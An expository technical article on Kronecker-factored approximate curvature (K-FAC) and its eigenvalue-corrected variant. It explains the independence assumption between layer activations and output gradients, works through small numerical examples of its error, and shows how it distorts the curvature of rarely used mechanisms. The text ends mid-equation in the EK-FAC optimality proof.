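# Kronecker-factored curvature and the assumption that activations and gradients are independent

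## Background: gradients, curvature and why it must be approximated

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) estimates how sharply the loss of a neural network curves as its weights change. The loss measures how badly the network predicts its data, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The slope of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust them, and the curvature gives the rate at which that slope changes as the weights change. Describing the curvature exactly requires one number for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a network of practical size. K-FAC instead uses two small matrices per layer, one computed by averaging over the vectors that enter the layer and the other by averaging over the gradients that arrive at its output. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) refines this estimate by rescaling it with further measurements.

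*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training. Researchers now also use it to trace a language model's output back to examples in its training data, and to look for a network's functional components in its weights. In all these uses, the two averages omit which layer input occurred with which gradient.

### One layer on one input

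A layer multiplies its input vector, the activation a, by a matrix of weights, W. The layer's output, s = Wa, usually passes through a nonlinear function before reaching the next layer. A language model does this multiplication separately for each token (a word or a piece of one).

The network outputs a probability for each possible label, such as an image class or a candidate for the next token. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, works backwards from the log-probability of one chosen label. At each layer it computes the output gradient, g, a vector whose entries are the rates at which the log-probability changes with each of the layer's outputs. Many papers differentiate the loss instead, which flips the sign of g. This does not affect the curvature matrices below, because g always appears in them multiplied by itself.

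Suppose the last layer of a two-label classifier has two inputs and two outputs. Its activation is a = (2, 1), and the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to the first label and 0.2 to the second. The classifier turns its outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax, so g is a vector with 1 in the place of the chosen label and 0 elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. For the first label, g = (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.2) = (0.2, −0.2).

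The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, and it does so multiplied by entry j of the activation. Its derivative is therefore gᵢ times aⱼ, and the four derivatives together form the outer product of g and a:

```
          [  0.2×2    0.2×1 ]     [  0.4    0.2 ]
g aᵀ  =   [                 ]  =  [             ]
          [ −0.2×2   −0.2×1 ]     [ −0.4   −0.2 ]
```

We can check the top-left entry by raising its weight by 0.01. The first output rises by 0.02, because the first activation is 2. The log-probability then rises by about 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, which is 0.4 times the change in the weight.

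The same rule holds for a weight matrix of any size. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient on one example has about 16.8 million entries, and the 8,192 numbers in the activation a and the output gradient g determine all of them. The gradient depends on a and g coming from the same example, which we can call their "pairing".

### Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for two weights is the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other moves. A small change v to the weights changes the loss by roughly gᵀv + ½vᵀHv, where g is the gradient. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards, and many algorithms that invert a curvature matrix cannot handle them.

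The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the Hessian's negative eigenvalues by leaving out part of the Hessian. The network maps weights to outputs, and a loss function maps outputs to a number, so differentiating the loss twice with respect to the weights gives two terms. The first is the Gauss-Newton matrix, JᵀCJ averaged over the data, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and C is the Hessian of the loss function with respect to those outputs. The second, which is left out, contains the second derivatives of each output with respect to the weights, multiplied by a residual, the slope of the loss at that output. Since the usual loss functions are convex in the outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix never has a negative eigenvalue.

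How much the Gauss-Newton matrix differs from the Hessian depends on the residuals. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) works through the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x₁)² + α(x₂ − x₁²)², a standard test problem with a curved valley. With α = 10, its formulas give a Hessian at the point (0, 1) with −38 and 20 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the Gauss-Newton matrix has 2 and 20 on its diagonal. The two matrices agree on the valley floor, where x₂ = x₁² and the second residual is zero. For networks, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference by the size of the residuals and the smoothness of the network, so the difference is zero when the model fits its data perfectly. A language model never fits its data perfectly, because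 text is never wholly predictable, so its Gauss-Newton matrix remains an approximation to the Hessian.

The Fisher matrix, F, is based on the model's predictions rather than its errors. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predicted distribution for an input. F is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and drawn labels. For a small change v to the weights, ½ vᵀFv approximates the resulting change in the model's predicted distribution, as given by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the Fisher curvature in some direction is zero, a small step in that direction leaves the predictions unchanged to second order.

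The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal for squared error and for softmax cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct label, the usual loss for classifiers and language models), because for these losses C does not depend on which label is correct. With softmax and predicted probabilities p, C has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. In the two-label example, its top-left entry is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The Fisher calculation gives the same number by averaging the squared output gradient for that entry over the two labels. The first label has probability 0.8 and a squared gradient of 0.2² = 0.04, and the second has probability 0.2 and a squared gradient of 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

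### Why the labels come from the model

Reusing the gradients that training already computes for the labels in the data gives a matrix called the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues point out that this name is misleading, because the training labels are not drawn from the model's distribution and averaging over them does not estimate the Fisher matrix.

The two-label classifier shows how much they can differ. Suppose the trained model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. With sampled labels, the top-left entry is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. With the training label, it is 0.01² = 0.0001, smaller by a factor of 99. At a probability of 0.999, the factor is 999. The better the model fits, the flatter the matrix computed from training labels makes the loss appear, and on perfectly fitted data that matrix is zero even though the curvature generally is not.

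The training-label matrix and the Fisher matrix converge if the model can match the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data for its capacity. Kunstner and colleagues think large networks are unlikely to meet these conditions, and even in one of their small linear regression tests the two matrices produced updates pointing in almost opposite directions. They accept that methods built on training labels often work well in optimisation, but suggest that these methods adapt to noise in the gradients rather than to curvature. Using training labels also takes no less computation than using a single sampled label per input, which gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix. Some later implementations of K-FAC still use training labels, so two programs called K-FAC may compute different matrices.

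### The Kronecker product

The Kronecker product, written ⊗, builds a large matrix from two small ones by replacing each entry of the first with that entry times the whole of the second. For example:

```
                          [ 6    0    3    0 ]
[ 2   1 ]     [ 3   0 ]   [ 0   10    0    5 ]
[ 1   2 ]  ⊗  [ 0   5 ] = [ 3    0    6    0 ]
                          [ 0    5    0   10 ]
```

Two properties make the Kronecker product useful. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small inverses, so only the small matrices need to be inverted. Its eigenvectors are Kronecker products of the small matrices' eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the product of one eigenvalue from each small matrix. Here the left factor has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the right factor has (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and 5. The Kronecker product of (1, 1) and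 (1, 0) is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is an eigenvector of the 4-by-4 matrix with eigenvalue 3 × 3 = 9. The other three eigenvalues are 15, 3 and 5.

Weight gradients fit this structure naturally. Stack the columns of the gradient computed earlier and the result is (0.4, −0.4, 0.2, −0.2), which is exactly a ⊗ g. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ. Averaged over the two possible labels, the Fisher matrix for this layer on this one input is

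```
[ 4   2 ]     [  0.16   −0.16 ]
[ 2   1 ]  ⊗  [ −0.16    0.16 ]
```

with no approximation at all. Over a whole data set, the Fisher matrix for the layer is the average of one such product per input. This average is the exact layer block, and F will stand for it from this point on. An average of Kronecker products is in general not itself a Kronecker product. K-FAC nevertheless puts a single one in its place, A ⊗ S. The activation factor A is the average of aaᵀ and the gradient factor S the average of ggᵀ, and the step from F to A ⊗ S is where the assumption of independence comes in.

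### The size of the problem

This approximation greatly reduces memory use. A square layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ordinary size in a language model, has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, weights. Its exact layer block has a row and a column for each weight, and so about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes per entry, the block would take 1.1 petabytes, and a model has dozens or hundreds of layers. The factors A and S are 4,096 by 4,096 each, so each has 16.8 million entries and the pair takes 134 megabytes.

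Inverting the exact block is even less feasible than storing it. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so the exact block takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations and the two factors take about 1.4 × 10¹¹. Computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹ applies the factored inverse to a weight gradient V without forming the large matrix.

Keeping only the diagonal of F, one number per weight, takes less storage and computation but discards every interaction between weights. Martens and Grosse describe neural network curvature as highly non-diagonal and the practical gains from diagonal methods as limited. The two Kronecker factors take twice the storage of the diagonal and approximate all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries of F.

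K-FAC usually also treats each layer separately by setting the curvature between weights in different layers to zero. This approximation is different from the Kronecker one and introduces its own errors. Martens and Grosse also give a version that keeps some of the coupling between neighbouring layers.

### Mechanisms

Here, a mechanism is a part of the weights that does one job and matters on only some inputs. For example, a set of weights in a language model might close brackets. On text without brackets, a small change to those weights would not change the predictions, so that text would add nothing to the curvature in the direction of those weights.

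The simplest mechanism is a weight pattern uvᵀ, which responds to activations along a direction v and produces output along a direction u. On an input with activation a and output gradient g, the slope of the log-probability along this pattern is (g·u)(a·v). In the exact layer block, the pattern's curvature is the average of (g·u)²(a·v)² over inputs. An input adds to that average only if its activation has a component along v and its output gradient has one along u. If the activations have a component along v only on some inputs, and the gradients have one along u only on others, the curvature is zero, however large those components are.

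### From optimisation to interpretation

K-FAC began as a way to approximate the natural gradient, the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. The natural gradient is the direction that improves the objective most for a given change in the model's predictions. An earlier approach, Hessian-free optimisation, used curvature without storing the curvature matrix. It typically needed about 100 updates, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that used diagonal curvature, but each update could take hundreds of inner iterations. Martens and Grosse wanted updates of similar quality that took a few times the computation of a plain gradient, and the Kronecker factors made that possible.

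Three years later, *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the eigenvalues. By the time Dangel and colleagues wrote their tutorial, K-FAC was also being used to estimate a network's uncertainty, prune weights, merge models and compute influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a model's output. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes and how, have since started using the same factored matrices.

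The newer uses need a more accurate approximation than training did. An optimiser with a poor estimate of curvature takes a poor step, then computes a new gradient and takes another. It also uses damping, a small constant added to every eigenvalue before the inversion, which Martens and Grosse consider indispensable and which partly compensates for errors in the approximate Fisher matrix. Influence scores use damping too, but no later step corrects their errors. When someone infers a mechanism from the eigenvectors of a curvature matrix, the matrix itself is the evidence, so any structure that the Kronecker product has added or removed directly affects the conclusion.

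## What the independence assumption says exactly

K-FAC's formula for a layer takes a few lines to derive, and only one of them is an approximation. On one input the weight gradient, stacked column by column, is a ⊗ g. With E for the average over inputs and sampled labels:

```
F  =  E[ (a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ ]      definition of the exact layer block
   =  E[ (a ⊗ g)(aᵀ ⊗ gᵀ) ]     transpose of a Kronecker product
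   =  E[ aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ ]            because (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ T) = PR ⊗ QT
   ≈  E[ aaᵀ ] ⊗ E[ ggᵀ ]       K-FAC's approximation
   =  A ⊗ S
```

The fourth line replaces an average of products with a product of averages. The weight in row i and column j has derivative gᵢaⱼ, and the weight in row k and column l has derivative gₖaₗ. The entry of F for this pair is E[aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ], which K-FAC replaces with E[aⱼaₗ] E[gᵢgₖ]. Martens and Grosse interpret this step as an assumption that the products aⱼaₗ are statistically independent of the products gᵢgₖ. Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks*, state the stronger assumption that a and g themselves are independent. They consider its theoretical basis unclear and blame the assumption for the poor quality of the approximation.

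A single logistic unit shows the size of the error. The unit has two weights, −ln 3 and ln 3, and turns its weighted sum s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of the label "yes". Its first activation is always 1, so its first weight acts as a bias (a constant added to the sum). Suppose the data consist of two equally common inputs, a = (1, 1) and a = (1, 3). The unit gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on (1, 1) and 0.9 on (1, 3). The average of g² over sampled labels is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 on (1, 1) and 0.09 on (1, 3). Then:

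```
F      =  ½ ( 0.25 [ 1  1 ]  +  0.09 [ 1  3 ] )  =  [ 0.17  0.26 ]
                   [ 1  1 ]          [ 3  9 ]       [ 0.26  0.53 ]

A ⊗ S  =  [ 1  2 ]  ×  0.17                      =  [ 0.17  0.34 ]
          [ 2  5 ]                                  [ 0.34  0.85 ]
```

K-FAC overestimates the curvature of the second weight by 60%. The unit's prediction is more confident on the input with the larger activation, so the output gradient is typically smaller there, but K-FAC applies the average of 0.17 to both inputs.

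Computing A and S requires no record of the pairing. If we swap the output gradients of the two inputs, A and S stay the same, but the exact block becomes

```
[ 0.17  0.42 ]
[ 0.42  1.17 ]
```

K-FAC's matrix, A ⊗ S, is the average of this block and the true one. For a data set of any size, it is the average of the exact blocks over every way of matching the activations with the output gradients.

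### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Discussions of K-FAC use "independent" and "average" in several senses, only one of which matches the assumption in the fourth line above.

One common statement is that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution. This concerns how examples relate to one another, not how a and g relate within an example. It is harmless because it only affects how quickly an average over a finite sample approaches the true average. In the logistic example, drawing more inputs would not bring 0.85 closer to 0.53. Dependence between examples causes trouble, however, when it arises inside the network. Batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, so the output on one example depends on the others. *Continual Learning with Extended Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2020) treats the standard approximation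 as invalid in that case and extends it to include relations between examples.

Both K-FAC and the exact block F average curvature over inputs. If a mechanism matters on one input in a thousand, its curvature in F is a thousandth of its curvature on that input, and nobody can tell from F alone which input contributed what. A better approximation to F would not fix this. Unlike K-FAC, however, F multiplies before it averages, so every term in it combines an activation with the output gradient from the same input.

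K-FAC assumes that the activation a and the output gradient g are independent across the input distribution, so knowing a would not change which values of g are likely. The Kronecker product is exact for a single input, so the assumption is about how a and g vary together from one input to the next.

K-FAC needs a further assumption about tokens when it is applied to language models. A layer applies the same weights at every token, so its gradient on a text is a sum over tokens, and the outer product of that sum contains terms that combine different tokens. Treating each token as a separate example drops those terms. Koroko and colleagues describe a similar situation in convolutional networks, which reuse weights across the positions of an image. For these networks, K-FAC also assumes that the statistics are the same at every position and that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated.

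### The discarded covariance

Subtracting K-FAC's matrix from the exact block gives

```
F − A ⊗ S  =  E[ (aaᵀ − A) ⊗ (ggᵀ − S) ]
```

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The four terms are F, −A ⊗ S, −A ⊗ S and A ⊗ S, and two of them cancel, leaving F − A ⊗ S. Each entry of this difference is the covariance between an entry aⱼaₗ of aaᵀ and an entry gᵢgₖ of ggᵀ, so K-FAC discards exactly these covariances.

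For the second weight of the logistic unit, the squared activation is 1 on one input and 9 on the other, with a mean of 5. The average squared output gradients on those inputs are 0.25 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.17. The covariance is ½[(1 − 5)(0.25 − 0.17) + (9 − 5)(0.09 − 0.17)] = −0.32, which equals the mean of the products, 0.53, minus the product of the means, 0.85. The entry for the bias weight is correct because its activation never varies.

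The formula also gives the error for any weight pattern uvᵀ. The true curvature along the pattern minus K-FAC's estimate is the covariance between (a·v)² and (g·u)². If the activation tends to be large along v on the same inputs where the output gradient is large along u, the covariance is positive and K-FAC's estimate is too low. If they tend to be large on different inputs, the estimate is too high. Similarly, the true total curvature (the sum of the diagonal) minus K-FAC's estimate is the covariance between the squared lengths of a and g. For the logistic unit, the true total is 0.70 and K-FAC's estimate is 1.02.

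The randomness of the sampled labels does not contribute to this error, because a is fixed once the input is fixed, and the labels enter only through the average of ggᵀ on that input. This average describes how sharply the loss curves with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC is wrong when this curvature is correlated across inputs with the products of activations.

Dangel and colleagues derive the same two factors from a least-squares problem. The single matrix B that minimises the sum of squared differences from every example's ggᵀ is the average, S. Each input keeps its own aaᵀ, but S replaces its ggᵀ, so averaging only the ggᵀ side in advance already loses the pairing between each example's aaᵀ and ggᵀ.

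### The exact block as a table

Rearranging the entries of F shows how much structure the covariance can contain. F has one block for each pair of activation entries, and each block has one number for each pair of output-gradient entries. Koroko and colleagues flatten each block into a row and stack the rows into a table, so that each row corresponds to a pair of activation entries and each column to a pair of output-gradient entries.

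For the two-label classifier on its single input, a = (2, 1), the block [4 2; 2 1] ⊗ [0.16 −0.16; −0.16 0.16] becomes

```
[ 4 ]
[ 2 ]   ×   [ 0.16   −0.16   −0.16   0.16 ]
[ 2 ]
[ 1 ]
```

Every row of this table is a multiple of the same row, so it has rank one. Each input contributes one rank-one table, and the table for F is their average, whose rank can be as high as the number of inputs or the number of distinct pairs, whichever is smaller. With 4,096 activations and 4,096 outputs, there are about 8.4 million pairs on each side, so the table could need that many rank-one terms. K-FAC keeps a single term, with the entries of A as its column and those of S as its row. The difference between the table for F and this term is the table of covariances.

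K-FAC's term is generally not the best single term. Rearranging a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so the closest Kronecker product to F, measured by squared error, corresponds to the closest rank-one table. The singular value decomposition, which splits a table into rank-one terms ordered by size, gives this table as its first term. Koroko and colleagues compute this best term without forming F. In their equations, the best activation factor is proportional to an average of aaᵀ in which each input has weight gᵀSg, where S is now the best gradient factor. Likewise, the best gradient factor is proportional to an average of ggᵀ with weights aᵀAa, where A is now the best activation factor. K-FAC weights every input equally. The unequal weights recover some of the pairing between activations and gradients, because inputs with large output gradients count for more in the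 activation factor.

In the logistic example, the best single Kronecker product is F itself, because the unit has only one output and the table therefore has a single column and rank one. K-FAC still gives 0.85 where F has 0.53. So an exact layer block can be a Kronecker product without being the Kronecker product of A and S.

### Why the activations and gradients are already uncorrelated

Sampling labels from the model's own distribution guarantees a weak form of the independence that K-FAC needs. At the output of a softmax classifier, g is the one-hot vector of the sampled label minus the predicted probabilities p. The one-hot vector averages to p, so g averages to p − p = 0. For the two-label classifier with p = (0.8, 0.2), the average is 0.8 × (0.2, −0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.8, 0.8) = (0, 0).

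The gradient also averages to zero in earlier layers, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the output by a matrix that depends on the input but not on the sampled label. Since this is true for each input separately, g is uncorrelated with anything the network computes from the input. *Appendices for the ICML paper "Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature"* prove this as a general lemma, which covers the entries of a and products of those entries.

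Being uncorrelated is much weaker than being independent. On the input (1, 1), the logistic unit's g is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. On (1, 3), it is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1. g averages zero on both inputs, so a and g are uncorrelated. But the average of g² is 0.25 on the first input and 0.09 on the second, so g still depends on a. K-FAC's assumption concerns squares and products, so checking for correlation between activations and output gradients doesn't test it. The check would find no correlation in this example, or in any other with sampled labels, however bad K-FAC's approximation was.

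The lemma's guarantee does not hold if the labels come from the training data, a caveat given in the appendices. The average of gaᵀ is then the ordinary training gradient, up to its sign, and is zero only where training has reached a stationary point.

### The error in cumulants

Martens and Grosse break the error into parts using cumulants, which extend the mean and covariance to larger groups of variables. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The third-order cumulant κ(x, y, z) is the average product of the three variables' deviations from their means. The fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the part accounted for by their pairwise covariances.

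A general formula expresses the average of a product of four variables as a sum of 15 terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into groups. Each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. For aⱼ, aₗ, gᵢ and gₖ, the lemma on sampled labels removes every term in which an output gradient forms a group alone, because its mean is zero. It also removes every term in which one activation and one output gradient form a pair, because their covariance is zero. Ten terms disappear in this way, which leaves

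```
E[aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ]  =  κ(aⱼ, aₗ, gᵢ, gₖ)
              +  E[aⱼ] κ(aₗ, gᵢ, gₖ)
              +  E[aₗ] κ(aⱼ, gᵢ, gₖ)
              +  Cov(aⱼ, aₗ) E[gᵢgₖ]
              +  E[aⱼ] E[aₗ] E[gᵢgₖ]
```

The last two terms add up to E[aⱼaₗ] E[gᵢgₖ], which is K-FAC's entry. The other three are the error, and they match Martens and Grosse's formula.

The cumulant terms add up to the covariance from before. Writing each activation as its mean plus a deviation splits Cov(aⱼaₗ, gᵢgₖ) into the covariance of gᵢgₖ with the product of the two deviations, plus two terms that each multiply the covariance of gᵢgₖ with one activation by the mean of the other. Because g averages to zero on every input, these covariances are the fourth-order and third-order cumulants. For the logistic unit's second weight, the activation deviates from its mean of 2 by −1 or +1. The squared deviation is always 1, so the fourth-order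 term is zero. The third-order cumulant is −0.08, and it appears twice, each time multiplied by the mean of 2, which gives −0.32 again.

The means of a layer's activations multiply the third-order terms, so if those means were all zero, only the fourth-order term would remain. Many networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, so each activation has a positive mean unless it is zero on every input. The constant bias input has a mean of 1. In such layers, K-FAC loses accuracy when the squared output gradients rise or fall with the activations.

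If the activations and output gradients are jointly Gaussian, the error is zero because all cumulants of a Gaussian above second order vanish. More directly, sampled labels make a and g uncorrelated, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. Without sampled labels, the Gaussian assumption would not be enough, because products such as Cov(aⱼ, gᵢ) Cov(aₗ, gₖ) would remain in the error.

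Martens and Grosse know of no argument that real networks should be close to Gaussian in this sense. They measured the cumulants in one small network, partly trained to classify handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 20 units each. For each pair of weights, the absolute sizes of the three error terms add up to an upper limit on the error. Summed over all pairs in the middle four layers, this limit was 4,134.6 and the actual error was 2,894.4, or 70% of the limit. The three terms therefore only partly cancelled, and the higher-order cumulants were a fair guide to the size of the error. Both numbers are absolute totals, and finding the error relative to F would require dividing by the total size of F's entries.

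### When the approximation is exact

The discarded covariance is zero whenever aaᵀ or the average of ggᵀ is the same on every input. This is trivially true for a data set with one example. It is also true for a deep linear network (a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them) trained with squared loss, a result that Dangel and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Bernacchia and colleagues.

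Squared loss corresponds to a model that predicts a Gaussian distribution with the network's output as its mean and a fixed variance, here 1. A sampled label is the output plus random noise ε, which has the same distribution on every input, and the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the output is ε. If M is the product of the weight matrices after the layer in question, backpropagation gives g = Mᵀε, which does not depend on the input. S is then MᵀM, and F is exactly A ⊗ MᵀM. For example, if the later layers add the layer's first output to twice its second, g is (ε, 2ε), and the average of ggᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) on every input.

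Changing any part of this set-up generally breaks the result:

- With softmax cross-entropy in place of squared loss, the gradient at the output has a variance of p(1 − p) for each label, which depends on the model's prediction and so on the input.
- With nonlinear functions between the layers, backpropagation also multiplies by the slopes of those functions, which depend on the input.
- With training labels in place of sampled ones, ε becomes the model's actual error on each example.

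Dangel and colleagues use the deep linear network to test K-FAC software. Their program must reproduce each layer's Gauss-Newton matrix when it uses the exact output curvature, and come within about 5% of it when it draws 25,000 labels per example. They note that K-FAC with training labels differs from the empirical Fisher even in this network. K-FAC is also exact only within each layer, because weights in different layers of a deep linear network interact.

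For the same reason, the factorization is exact for the last layer of any network trained with squared loss, even if the earlier layers are nonlinear. There g is ε itself, so S is the identity matrix and F is A ⊗ S whatever the activations are.

In these squared-loss cases a and g are fully independent, which is more than K-FAC needs to be exact. It is exact if and only if the products aⱼaₗ have zero covariance with the products gᵢgₖ. Consider a layer with one output, a bias and one other activation, a, which takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Let the average of g² at these values be 4, 8, 2 and 6, respectively. Both a² and g² average 5 overall, so K-FAC estimates the curvature of the weight as 25. The exact value is (9×4 + 1×8 + 1×2 + 9×6)/4 = 25. In both the K-FAC and exact matrices, the entry linking the weight to the bias is zero and the entry for the bias is 5. K-FAC therefore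 reproduces the whole block even though the average squared output gradient varies fourfold with the activation. Such a cancellation would be a coincidence in a real network, and Martens and Grosse doubt that any realistic set of assumptions would make their approximation exact.

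## How the approximation treats mechanisms that serve different inputs

K-FAC is inaccurate when products of activations vary together with products of output gradients, and mechanisms cause them to do so. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. When a mechanism is not in use, the activation may have no component along its input direction, and the output gradient may have none along its output direction. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) that K-FAC cannot represent weights that rarely receive an activation and also rarely receive a large gradient.

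The three examples below are invented and small enough to check by hand. The layer has two inputs and two outputs, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). Both a and g always have length one. The sign of g is random, as it would be if the label were sampled from two equally likely options, and it does not affect the curvature.

### Two separate mechanisms

Suppose that 60% of inputs have a = e₁ and g = ±e₁, and the other 40% have a = e₂ and g = ±e₂. Only the weight from input 1 to output 1 affects predictions on the larger group, and only the weight from input 2 to output 2 affects predictions on the smaller one. The other two weights have no effect on either group. For instance, the weight from input 1 to output 2 can change output 2 only when input 1 is active, and the predictions do not depend on output 2 then.

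The activation factor A and the gradient factor S both have 0.6 and 0.4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact block F and K-FAC's matrix are then diagonal too, with one curvature for each pairing of an activation with an output gradient:

| Activation, output gradient | Exact curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| e₁, e₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| e₁, e₂ | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| e₂, e₁ | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
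| e₂, e₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

K-FAC's total of 1 is correct because the lengths of a and g never vary, but 48% of that total belongs to the two idle weights. K-FAC assigns 0.24 to each idle weight and only 0.16 to the second mechanism. Keeping only the three largest eigenvalues would therefore discard a working mechanism and retain two weights that do nothing.

K-FAC's matrix would be exact if the activation a and the gradient g were independent, in which case all four pairings would occur, on 36%, 24%, 24% and 16% of inputs.

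The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of K-FAC's error here is 0.48 and the norm of F is 0.72, so the relative error is 67%. Choosing better factors would not help much. The Kronecker product closest to F has 0.6 for the first mechanism and zero for everything else, including the second mechanism. Its relative error is still 55%.

### Rare mechanisms

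The same calculation works for a mechanism that is active on any fraction p of inputs. Suppose that on those inputs the activation has a component of size α along the mechanism's input direction, and the output gradient has a component of size γ along the mechanism's output direction. Both components are zero on all other inputs. The curvature on an active input is α²γ², so the exact average curvature is pα²γ². K-FAC averages the squared activation and gradient components separately and multiplies the results, which gives pα² × pγ² = p²α²γ².

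A mechanism that matters on one input in a thousand keeps a thousandth of its curvature in F and a millionth in K-FAC. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes the sharp directions of individual examples as largely cancelling when curvature is averaged over data, leaving them in a low-curvature background. Strictly, nothing cancels in F, because no input contributes negative curvature. Averaging multiplies the curvature of these directions by p, the fraction of inputs on which they matter, and factoring can multiply it by p again.

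K-FAC multiplies a mechanism's curvature by the fraction of inputs it is active on twice instead of once, which can change which mechanisms look important. A mechanism that is active on 1% of inputs, with a curvature of 50 on each, has an exact average curvature of 0.5. One that is active on 20% of inputs, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an exact average of 0.2. K-FAC gives 0.005 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

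The p² rule holds only if no other mechanism uses either direction. If the activation has the same component on a larger fraction r of inputs, K-FAC's estimate becomes rpα²γ². This estimate is correct when r is 1, as it is for an activation present on every input, such as the constant bias. Sharing a direction can also make the estimate far too high. If the activation component and the gradient component each appear on half the inputs, but appear together on only 1%, K-FAC's estimate is 0.25α²γ² and the exact value is 0.01α²γ².

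When a layer has many separate mechanisms, K-FAC assigns almost all of its curvature to weights that connect one mechanism's input to another's output, although those inputs and outputs never occur together. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 equally frequent mechanisms, each with its own input and output. The diagonal of F then has 100 entries of 0.01 and 9,900 zeros. Each Kronecker factor is 0.01 times the identity matrix, so K-FAC gives all 10,000 weights a curvature of 0.0001, and 99% of the total falls on the 9,900 weights that no mechanism uses.

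K-FAC's matrix now assigns the same curvature to every weight, so it doesn't show which weights are in use or how many. Its relative error is 99.5%. No single Kronecker product could do better, because F is a sum of 100 mutually orthogonal Kronecker products of equal norm, and one product can account for at most 1% of the squared norm.

### EK-FAC remeasures the eigenvalues

EK-FAC corrects the curvature along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors. It works in four steps:

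1. Compute A and S as in K-FAC.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of S. Each combination gives a weight pattern uᵢvⱼᵀ, which is an eigenvector of A ⊗ S.
3. On each input, with a sampled label, compute the component of the weight gradient along each pattern, (g·uᵢ)(a·vⱼ).
4. Square these components and average them over inputs and sampled labels. The averages replace K-FAC's eigenvalues.

The two sets of eigenvalues differ only in the order of multiplying and averaging:

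```
K-FAC:    E[(a·vⱼ)²]  ×  E[(g·uᵢ)²]
EK-FAC:   E[(a·vⱼ)² (g·uᵢ)²]
```

EK-FAC restores the covariance that K-FAC discards, but only along these patterns. In the example with two mechanisms, the eigenvectors of both factors are e₁ and e₂. The activation and the output gradient both have a component along e₁ on 60% of inputs, so the first eigenvalue is 0.6. No input has both an activation component along e₁ and an output-gradient component along e₂, so the next eigenvalue is 0. The other two are 0 and 0.4, and EK-FAC reproduces F exactly.

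The correction requires storing one more number per weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the storage EK-FAC needs for a layer with M inputs and P outputs as M² + P² numbers for the eigenvectors and MP for the eigenvalues. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and four bytes per number, that is about 201 megabytes, compared with 134 for the two factors alone.

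### What the optimality result guarantees

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* proves that EK-FAC is always at least as close to F as K-FAC is, measured by the Frobenius norm. The proof is short. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are K-FAC's eigenvectors. K-FAC and EK-FAC both have the form QDQᵀ, where D is diagonal, and they differ only in D. Rotating a matrix does not change its Frobenius norm, so we can measure the error after rotating everything into the eigenvectors' coordinates:

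```
‖F − QDQᵀ‖²  =  ‖QᵀFQ − D‖²
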